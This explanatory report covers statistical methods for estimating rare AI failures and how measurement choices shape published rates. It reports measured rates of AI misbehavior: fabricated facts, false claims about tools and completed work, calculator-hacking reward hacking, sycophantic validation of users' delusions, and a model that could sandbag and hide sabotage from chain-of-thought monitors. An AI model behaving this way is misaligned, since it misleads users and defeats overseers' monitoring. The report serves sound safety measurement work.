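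The threshold is therefore the rate at which a behavior has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. For rare events, the number of appearances closely follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number. An expected number of 20 gives a 0.5% chance of nine or fewer. The sample had about 700,000 turns, and 20 divided by 700,000 is 2.86 per 100,000, or one in 35,000. (Requiring one appearance instead of ten, and allowing for one new type instead of ten, turns the same calculation into the rule of three.)

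The limit on the number of new types hardly affects the result, since allowing for 100 would raise the threshold only to about 3.4 per 100,000. The assumption that the audit catches every type that appears at least ten times in its sample matters much more. If the audit recognized only one instance in five and still needed to recognize ten, the threshold would be about 14 per 100,000. In support of the assumption, Williams and colleagues report that the audit would have found calculator hacking, the disguised use of a browser as a calculator, before the model's release, but they call this evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behavior. The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic, but at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a behavior just below the threshold would still occur about 71,000 times a day.

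### Estimating rarer behavior

Checking more conversations is the simplest way to study rarer behavior but quickly becomes expensive. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. They suggest stratified sampling, in which investigators divide the traffic by apparent risk, check a larger share of the riskier conversations, and weight the results to match the original proportions.

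Suppose a behavior occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and 80% of the cases fall in the 1% of traffic with the highest risk scores. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain one case on average. If investigators instead sampled 50,000 conversations from the risky 1% and 50,000 from the rest, they would expect 40 cases in the first group, enough for a reasonable estimate. The second group would probably contain none, and by the rule of three its true rate could then be as high as six in 100,000, six times the overall rate. Stratified sampling therefore measures failures very well where people expect them, but a low estimate is much less reassuring about failures in conversations with low risk scores.

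Pinterest uses a similar method. It is more likely to sample items that have many views or a high risk score, then weights each item to cancel out the extra chance. With the same labeling budget, Pinterest found 6 to 11 times as many violations this way as by sampling on views alone. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with moderate use. This happened because a few items that were unlikely to be sampled carried such large weights that they dominated the estimate.

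Importance sampling applies the same idea to a model's inputs or replies. Researchers sample from a distribution Q that produces more failures than the original distribution P, and weight each failure x by P(x)/Q(x), the ratio of its probabilities under the two. The average of these weights over all the samples, with non-failures counted as zero, estimates the original failure rate. Q must be able to produce every failure that P can, or the estimate will leave some out.

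Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often a model gives a bad reply to a particular prompt. They altered the model's internal activity to make bad replies more likely, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results. For 313 harmful requests on five open models, the estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies per request, with a tenth as many samples. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely reply, but with 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

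Those requests test whether a model helps people cause harm. Angell and colleagues' test of sycophancy and invented facts, which used 20 leading questions for each, is more relevant to users' interests. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling, and its advantage was greatest when bad replies were rarest. They chose prompts likely to cause trouble because most ordinary prompts produce these failures too rarely for them to check their estimates, so their results do not give a rate for ordinary use. Importance sampling also needs access to the model's weights and relies on an automated judge that can make mistakes.

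They also had another model rephrase the harmful requests without trying to trick the target, and the probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A test of a single phrasing may therefore reveal very little about how a model will respond to thousands of people who ask the same thing in their own words.

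In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. They first estimate each prompt's chance of producing a bad reply. Q(n) is the value that this chance exceeds for only one prompt in n. They assume that, for large n, −log(−log Q(n)) increases linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it to estimate Q(n) for larger n.

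Suppose the line puts Q(100) at one in a million and Q(1,000) at one in 100,000. Then −log Q(n) has fallen by a sixth, and because the line is straight, it falls by a sixth of its current value each time n grows tenfold. Q(100,000) is therefore about one in 3,000. So a test of 1,000 prompts can be used to predict a risk far higher than that of any prompt in the test.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances, using up to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. On multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying a model's weights elsewhere, the predicted probability for the worst prompt was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. But their larger sets were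 at most about a thousand times the size of the small ones, and they did not test what happens when users start asking different things. Extrapolating to billions of real conversations assumes that the pattern continues, and that assumption would fail for a model that changes its behavior when the stakes change.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes training models so that their rare failures follow a more predictable pattern. It also warns that deliberately provoking many severe failures, as importance sampling can require, may be dangerous.

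All these methods work best when investigators can produce failures or come close. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for a way to estimate the chance of an output without finding any input that causes it. They used very small models and artificial inputs, and picked single words or word fragments that the models produced for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, but let each estimation method run it only 65,536 times.

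One method records the model's internal activity just before it chooses a word and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, and counts how many of the billions of artificial combinations would produce the target word. This method beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better than both. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other, which can bias the estimate. Wu and Hilton think such methods are worth developing for cases where searching for a bad input is hopeless. So far they have tested them only on single-word outputs, which are very different from deception that unfolds over a conversation.

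### When cases cluster within users

The simple error margins above assume that the sampled conversations are independent. This is a good approximation when a developer samples randomly from a huge service's traffic over a given period, because the sample will rarely include the same user twice. It is a poor approximation when the sample contains many conversations from each user, as with donated chat histories or one business's help-desk logs.

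Suppose a sample of a million conversations has 20 from each of 50,000 users, and the expected number of cases is 100. If the cases are independent, the count will usually fall between about 80 and 120. If each affected user instead accounts for ten cases, the sample will contain about ten affected users, give or take six, so the count could easily be anywhere from 40 to 160.

Survey statisticians use the design effect to measure how much information a sample loses when a user's conversations are correlated. It equals 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of conversations per user and ρ is the correlation between two conversations with the same user. Here ρ is about 0.47 and the design effect is 10, so the million conversations are as informative as 100,000 independent ones.

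Clustering also weakens the rule of three. If the sample contained no cases, the usual bound would be three per million conversations. But if cases are confined to a few users, the relevant sample size is 50,000 users, and up to three in 50,000 could be affected. If half of the affected users' conversations went wrong, the rate could be as high as 30 per million conversations.

Cases can also cluster in time, for instance after an update that makes a model flatter users more. Pinterest averages its daily rates over a week to reduce random error, but Dobi and colleagues warn that averaging helps less when the daily rates are correlated. If every pair of days had a correlation of 0.5, the weekly average would have twice the random error it would have if the days were independent.

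Analysts can allow for clustering by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The 65,704 pairs came from only 82 papers, and pairs from the same paper were likely to resemble each other. The researchers therefore drew 82 papers at random with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the Rogan–Gladen estimate from all the pairs in those papers. They did this 10,000 times, also varying the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, and used the middle 95% of the results as their confidence interval. For chatbot conversations, analysts can resample users, keeping each user's conversations together. Outsiders who receive only the total number of cases can't do this, because they don't know which cases came from the same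 user.

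## How often ChatGPT misleads users in production traffic

According to OpenAI's own measurements, between 0.32% and 1.13% of ChatGPT replies from GPT-5.4 Thinking, which writes out a chain of thought before answering, contained a fabricated fact, a false claim about the model's work or a similar failure in March 2026. The figures come from OpenAI's study of how well it could forecast misbehavior before a release, which checked the forecasts by measuring what the models did afterwards. Those measurements are better evidence than the forecasts of how often ChatGPT misleads people, and apparently no other developer has published anything comparable.

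### How the study worked

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It starts with conversations between users and a model already in service, such as GPT-5.2. A program picks users' messages at random and discards everything that came after each one in its conversation. The new model, in this case GPT-5.4, then writes the next reply.

Suppose Dana asked GPT-5.2 which local mill sells the cheapest flour, and it quoted a price it had never looked up. The simulation would discard that answer and have GPT-5.4 answer the same question. It would stop after that one reply, so it couldn't show how Dana would have reacted or whether GPT-5.4 would have admitted the truth when pressed. The researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but the forecasts didn't improve meaningfully.

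An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has named yet. The researchers add any important ones to their list of categories and set the grading instructions for each. The list for GPT-5.4 had 20 categories. GPT-5 Thinking, set to reason at length, grades whether the last reply in each conversation belongs in a category. For categories such as lying about tools, it also reads the new model's chain of thought. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.

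After the release, the same grader applies the same instructions to the new model's real replies. This makes the comparison fair, but the grader's mistakes affect both the forecast and the measured rate. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly while both are half the true rate.

The study used about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from March 12 to 26, 2026. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, improved their simulation after the release, and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The researchers therefore registered the final forecasts without having seen the outcomes, but after the model was already in use.

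### The rates for GPT-5.4

Eight of the 20 categories cover ways of misleading users or avoiding their requests. These are the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresented work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
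| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claimed real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| False claims of background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

In this study, a fabricated fact is a claim the model presents as true although its own chain of thought indicates otherwise. Misrepresented work means claiming to have finished a task or answered a question without having done so. A model makes a false claim about tools if it misreports what a tool returned or invents a result. The table omits a ninth category, in which the model's reasoning mentions that it is being evaluated, because that doesn't in itself mislead anyone.

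One reply can fall into several categories, and the published rates don't show how often this happens, so the share of replies with any failure could be anywhere from 0.32% to 1.13%. It would be 0.32%, the rate of fabricated facts, if every other failure occurred in a reply that also contained a fabricated fact, and 1.13%, the sum of all eight rates, if no two failures occurred in the same reply. The true share is probably below 1.13%, because a model that invents a search result will often state an invented fact as well.

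If failures are independent, someone who receives 100 replies has a 28% to 68% chance of getting at least one failure. Some of these failures would matter little. A model that claims to have tasted a sourdough loaf is unlikely to harm Dana, and a needless question wastes her time without deceiving her. A false claim to have checked her accounts could cost her a lot of money.

Honest mistakes seem to be more common than any of these behaviors. On prompts resembling ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI found at least one major factual error in 4.8% of replies from GPT-5 Thinking and 22.0% of replies from o3, an older reasoning model. These rates can't be compared precisely with GPT-5.4's 0.32% for fabricated facts, because both the measurement and the models differ. Still, a serious error that a user notices in ChatGPT's reply is probably an honest mistake.

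### Content that OpenAI's rules forbid

The other 11 categories cover disallowed content. Nine of them have measured rates for all four models, again per 100,000 replies:

| Content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
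| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

These rates are weak evidence of whether a model acted against its user. A model that helps a user commit fraud is doing what the user asked, though it may harm other people. The harassment category is ambiguous because it covers abuse of any person or group, so it would include both a model that insults its user and one that writes an insulting letter for its user.

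The two remaining categories are closer to harming the user. Replies that encouraged harmful dependence on the model or manipulated the user's relationship with it rose from 12.6 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2 to 32.1 in GPT-5.4. Replies that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs rose from 3.5 to 5.2.

### What changed between models

False claims about tools more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the biggest change among the misleading behaviors. That increase accounts for about 80% of the rise in the sum of the eight rates. Calculator hacking also tripled, from a much lower level, and fabricated facts rose by a fifth. Misrepresented work and concealed uncertainty barely changed. False claims of background work fell by about half, and needless requests for confirmation fell by more than half.

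From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, help with both kinds of wrongdoing fell by more than half, while harassment doubled and hate more than tripled.

Small changes between models may have nothing to do with the models themselves. Williams and colleagues found that, in a typical category, weekly rates varied more while one model was in service than they changed from one model to the next. Changes in what people asked may explain some of this variation, as may OpenAI's occasional changes to a model's standing instructions while it was in service. The largest changes between models exceeded the largest weekly variation, so the tripling of false claims about tools is probably real, but the rise in fabricated facts is uncertain.

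### Conversations outside the sample

The researchers left out Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. They also left out every conversation with an attached file, because their software couldn't process them. Dana's sixty invoices would therefore not have been in the sample, even though a request to check many documents gives a model an obvious opportunity to claim work it hasn't done.

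The study also covers only Thinking models, which spend longer reasoning. OpenAI tests the safety of some newer models at their lowest reasoning settings, such as Instant, because those settings account for the vast majority of use. Multiplying 1.13% by ChatGPT's billions of daily messages would therefore apply the Thinking models' rate mostly to replies produced at other settings. The rate for Instant replies could be higher or lower, and it would be harder to measure, because a model that writes little or no reasoning leaves less evidence of what information it had.

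### Calculator hacking and the 21-fold error

Calculator hacking, the disguised use of a browser as a calculator, first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most frequent misaligned behavior the study recorded in any model. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behavior as using a calculator tool to avoid citations, which suggests what the model may have been getting out of it. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.)

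The rate had fallen to 11.0 per 100,000 replies by GPT-5.2, and the simulation forecast a further drop to 1.7 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 35.2, about three times the GPT-5.2 rate and 21 times the forecast. In a sample of 700,000 replies, that is nearly 250 cases instead of the predicted 12.

Williams and colleagues looked for the cause of the forecast errors by simulating GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real traffic. Because these requests came from the right period, any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the artificial environment or from chance. To isolate the effect of changes in what people asked, they then compared these simulated replies with GPT-5.4's simulated replies to openings from GPT-5.2's traffic. The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched production perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor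 of about 2.5.

The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, which they have since corrected. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search returns different pages from one month to the next, and an agent may make hundreds of requests to files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

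To solve this, they had a second model imitate the tools, and tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. The second model could see what the tools had returned in the original task, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up similar requests in a database, and read some network services without changing them. A third model then tried to tell the simulated work from the real work. It mistook the simulation for real work 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about what guessing would produce. The test did not include ChatGPT's web searches, so it doesn't show that the new approach would have caught the rise in calculator hacking.

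### Forecasts against simpler guesses

OpenAI reports that the median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 6.7. Forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and model. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because fabricated facts are always far more common than extremism, so a forecaster who just repeated last year's figures would also get a high correlation.

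So the more demanding test was whether the simulation could beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. The researchers registered this test in advance. If K of N real replies belong in a category and the forecast rate is p, the forecast's score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

The score measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right, so lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave no evidence that it was more accurate (p = 0.66).

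Fabricated facts and calculator hacking lowered the simulation's score the most. The simulation forecast less than half the real rate of fabricated facts, while GPT-5.2's rate was much closer. This error offset about as much of the score as the simulation gained by correctly predicting the jump in false claims about tools. Its error on calculator hacking then put it behind GPT-5.2's rates overall. Under this scoring rule, a perfect forecast for calculator hacking alone would have put the simulation slightly ahead on average.

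OpenAI emphasizes the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation came closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of them. These are the changes a developer most needs to know about, but nobody can identify them before the release, and a forecast of no change is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in each. In the nine categories that changed less, the simulation was closer in only three.

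The researchers also compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already used before releases, which consists of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The test doesn't produce a rate for ordinary use, so they estimated one by fitting a line to the results for three earlier models. The simulation was more accurate in six of the nine categories where they could compare the two. A statistical test gave p = 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers don't count this as confirmation because they found and corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the simulation had appeared more accurate in eight of the nine categories, with p = 0.006.

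Another mistake made the assumption of no change look less accurate than it was. The registered rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2 was 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The simulation did not pass the test even though this mistake favored it.

The simulation did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across three releases, rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in seven. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it predicted would fall but which rose by two-thirds. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test predicted no change. Without those three, it got seven of ten right.

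### Public conversations as a substitute

Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were less accurate than those based on private data. When Williams and colleagues used the WildChat forecasts to predict which of two models would misbehave less often in real use, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Outside auditors should therefore be cautious about using WildChat to rank models.

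Outside auditors also usually can't read a model's chain of thought. When the researchers withheld it from the grader, the average error for the misaligned behaviors rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the method would work as well for other companies' models, since WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

### Why other OpenAI figures are higher

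OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a deception rate of about 2.1% for GPT-5 Thinking and 4.8% for o3. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Both documents define deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The rates come from automated monitors that read the chain of thought.

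The 1.6% figure for GPT-5.2 conflicts with the later study. The eight misleading behaviors in that study affected between 0.27% and 0.95% of replies, with the upper figure assuming that no two occurred in the same reply. Even that figure is well below 1.6%, so overlap can't explain the difference.

The definitions probably explain some of the difference. A monitor that looks for any mismatch between reasoning and reply can flag cases that fit none of the narrower categories. For example, the GPT-5 monitor counted decisions not to cite sources when the model's instructions required citations, even though in many of those cases there was nothing relevant to cite. The traffic differed too. The 1.6% comes from trials on some users before the release, while the later figure comes from conversations after it and excludes attachments and several products. Calculator hacking may have contributed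 to GPT-5.1's unusually high 7.7%, because the card counts reward hacking as deception.

The GPT-5 monitor flagged 2.1% of replies as deceptive, and correcting for its mistakes barely changes that figure if its test results apply to real traffic. OpenAI estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and that it caught 84% of deceptive replies, which gives a corrected rate of 2.0% (2.1% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84). But OpenAI measured both percentages on an internal collection of examples. If deception is rarer in real traffic than in that collection, a smaller share of the flags would be correct, and the true rate could be lower. The flagged replies also ranged from minor cases to more worrying ones, so 2.1% is not the rate of serious lies.

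GPT-5.2's rate of deception in real traffic was about a fifth of GPT-5.1's, even though it was more deceptive in two kinds of laboratory test. The tests revealed a real weakness that ordinary users seldom triggered. In one, OpenAI asked the models about images that it had removed and demanded an answer in a strict format, such as a single whole number. GPT-5.2 made up an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. The other used impossible coding tasks.

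None of the 20 categories covers sycophancy, so these rates leave it out, although flattery and easy agreement can mislead people as badly as a false claim about a tool. In early trials of GPT-5's faster, non-reasoning version, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with GPT-4o. It published only the reductions, so we don't know how common sycophancy was with either model.

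### Newer models and harder measurements

OpenAI still uses deployment simulation, but changes in the method make the rates hard to track over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported that some kinds of deception were more common than in GPT-5.4 and others less common. Fabricated facts appeared to have increased, but OpenAI suspected that the program that removes personal details from conversations was causing false flags. For example, if the program deleted a name from a user's question, the same name in the model's answer could look invented.

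In July, OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the simulation had changed too much for anyone to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. For example, its harassment forecast fell by 85%, from about 56 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the next family. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new method, it found no significant difference in harassment, so nearly all of the apparent improvement must have come from the change in measurement.

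Forecasts made with the new method were more consistent. When GPT-5.5 was simulated on its own traffic, the simulated rates of disallowed content were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates, and most of the larger errors could have been due to chance. Sol's forecast rate of disallowed sexual content was 0.07% of turns, 40% higher than GPT-5.5's, and its rate of disallowed responses on mental health was 0.02%, about 40% lower. These forecasts exclude OpenAI's separate safeguards, which can block a reply, so users should see less disallowed content than the rates imply.

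The grader relies on the chain of thought, so a falling deception rate could mean either that a model lies less or that it writes less about its lies. A better simulation can't fix this problem.

GPT-5.4 shows little sign of deliberate concealment. When OpenAI instructed it to control its reasoning, such as by avoiding certain words, it succeeded in only 0.3% of chains of thought 10,000 characters long. OpenAI also found GPT-5.4's reasoning slightly easier to monitor than GPT-5.2's, so the higher rates for GPT-5.4 could partly reflect better detection.

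That had changed by September, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to evade monitoring in tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned overall and did not find it hiding messages in innocent-looking text. But a grader that relies on written admissions would probably miss more of Astra's deception than of GPT-5.4's, so a lower measured rate for Astra would be weaker evidence of honesty.

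## How often conversations distort users' beliefs, values and decisions

OpenAI's list of misleading behaviors leaves out sycophancy, and a model that flatters a user may write nothing in its chain of thought that reveals it. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and two other institutions studied the risk to users instead. They searched about 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai, from December 12 to 19, 2025, for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt values that aren't their own or take actions they would regret. They found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300.

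### What the study measured

Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because transcripts seldom show whether this happened, the researchers mainly rated disempowerment potential, which is the risk that a conversation has one of these effects. It comes in three kinds:

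- Reality distortion potential is the risk that Claude gives the user a false picture of the world. If Dana suspects her brother of stealing from the till, Claude might tell her that one bad week proves it.
- Value judgment distortion potential arises when users hand their moral judgments to Claude. Dana might ask whether she is a bad sister and accept whatever it answers.
- Action distortion potential arises when users hand over decisions that depend on their values. Claude might write the message accusing her brother, which Dana sends unchanged.

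Each kind of distortion has four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. For reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion or inventing information is severe. For values and actions, the level depends more on how much of the judgment or decision the user leaves to the model. Ordinary mistakes, such as wrong calculations and broken code, don't count, and neither does role-play that the user knows is fiction.

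The researchers also rated four amplifying factors, which may make distortion more likely but aren't distortion themselves. These are authority projection (treating Claude as a superior, in extreme cases as a master or a god), emotional attachment, dependence on Claude for daily life, and vulnerability, such as being isolated or in a crisis.

### How Claude rated the conversations

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as requests for coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each for the three kinds of potential and the four amplifying factors. Clio grouped descriptions of the riskier conversations.

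The screening step seems to miss few relevant cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, Haiku discarded about 12% of those in which Opus found moderate or severe potential. If it discarded the same share in ordinary traffic, the true rates would be about 13% higher than the published ones.

The ratings are less certain. To check them, one person labeled 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus's ratings matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time.

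Being within one level is a lenient standard when there are only four. A classifier that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones. If all four levels were equally common, that classifier would score 75%, and random guessing would score 62.5%. The 96% figure is good evidence that Opus rarely mistakes a harmless conversation for a severe one, but much weaker evidence that it can tell moderate from severe, a distinction the headline rates depend on.

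Opus rated about 7,200 conversations as having moderate or severe reality distortion potential, including roughly 1,140 as severe. If it had wrongly rated a tenth of the roughly 6,000 moderate conversations as severe, more than half of the severe ratings would be mistakes. Harmless conversations could also inflate the count, since wrongly rating 1% of the 110,233 conversations as severe would produce about 1,100 false cases, nearly as many as all the severe cases Opus found. The 50 labeled conversations are too few to rule out a 1% error rate. Even if Opus made no such errors on them, the rule of three would allow a rate of up to 6%.

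The researchers found one systematic mistake in Opus's flagging. In the 539 conversations they examined that Opus had flagged for authority projection, a common pattern was users making Claude call *them* "Master", the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. They warn against treating their figures as precise estimates.

### The rates

Anthropic published these approximate rates, some of them only in a chart:

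| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
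| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Reality distortion is the most common kind at the severe level and action distortion at the moderate level, so the choice of cutoff determines which problem looks biggest. At a rate of 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential.

That rate isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's far lower figure for GPT-5.4, which reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies, so it doesn't show that Claude is worse. OpenAI counted replies rather than conversations, and a conversation can contain dozens of replies. Anthropic's category is also broader, because it includes invented information and confident claims about what other people are thinking.

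Rates vary widely by topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle (Anthropic's chart shows 9.5%) and in about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate for software development was below 1%, and because software accounted for about 40% of the conversations, it lowers the overall rates considerably. If software conversations contributed no cases at all, the rates for everything else would be about two-thirds higher than the published ones. A service that people use mainly for companionship could therefore have much higher rates than Claude.ai, even with the same model.

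The more severe a user's vulnerability or dependence, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or decisions. This could be because vulnerable people ask Claude for more guidance, because Claude answers them differently, or both.

### Signs that the distortion took hold

Opus also checked conversations with moderate or severe potential for signs of what the researchers call actualized disempowerment. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations, or roughly one in ten of those with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. It found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of all conversations, or about one in fifty of those with moderate or severe action distortion potential. It found no cases of distorted values.

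Sharma and colleagues call these figures a likely lower bound because the evidence has to appear in the conversation itself. A distorted belief generally counted only if the user expressed new or firmer conviction in something false, or reported having acted on it. A distorted action counted only if the user said both that they had acted under Claude's influence and that they regretted it or recognized that it didn't reflect their own judgment. If Dana sent the message, fell out with her brother and never mentioned it to Claude, Opus would have no evidence of a distorted action. The same would be true if she complained a week later in a new conversation, because Opus rated each conversation separately. The test for values was even stricter, because the user had to adopt a moral view from Claude and then disown it in the same conversation.

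People with distorted beliefs are especially unlikely to complain. In the cases that Opus found, users had ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories, and most still believed them. Users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted were much more direct, and the summaries include the phrase "it wasn't me".

The argument for a lower bound is convincing about missed cases, but it also assumes few false flags, which the researchers barely tested. They adjusted the instructions until Opus agreed with them on a handful of examples, and reasoned that a classifier prone to false flags would have made many obvious mistakes along the way. That process would reveal only a very bad classifier. Opus checked about 13,000 conversations for distorted actions and flagged around 270. If it had wrongly flagged just 1% of the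 13,000, about half of the 270 flags would be false.

The figures also can't show how much harm Claude caused. Someone who already believed he was under surveillance and thanked Claude for confirming it would count as a case, even though he might have been just as convinced without Claude.

### Agreement over many turns

In the conversations with reality distortion potential, Claude mostly agreed with what users already believed. In one severe cluster, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were watching them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges, sometimes more, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users asked whether they were crazy, took each answer as independent evidence, and came back with a more elaborate theory. The same pattern appeared in another cluster, where users believed they were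 prophets or gods.

This kind of sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude could distort beliefs. The next most common was false precision, such as giving exact odds for something nobody could know. Claude rarely invented things outright. The most frequent subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. Most of these conversations escalated.

Conversations about values and actions were more often steady, and users rarely pushed back. Some users asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude gave a confident verdict after hearing only one side. Others asked what to text someone they were attracted to, and Claude wrote the message, emojis included, and told them to wait three or four hours before sending it.

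The researchers estimated how common each pattern was by having Opus read descriptions of conversation clusters rather than the conversations themselves. For reality distortion, 132 descriptions covered 7,200 conversations, or about 55 each. Such descriptions tend to reflect the worst interpretation of the conversations, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact ranking of mechanisms.

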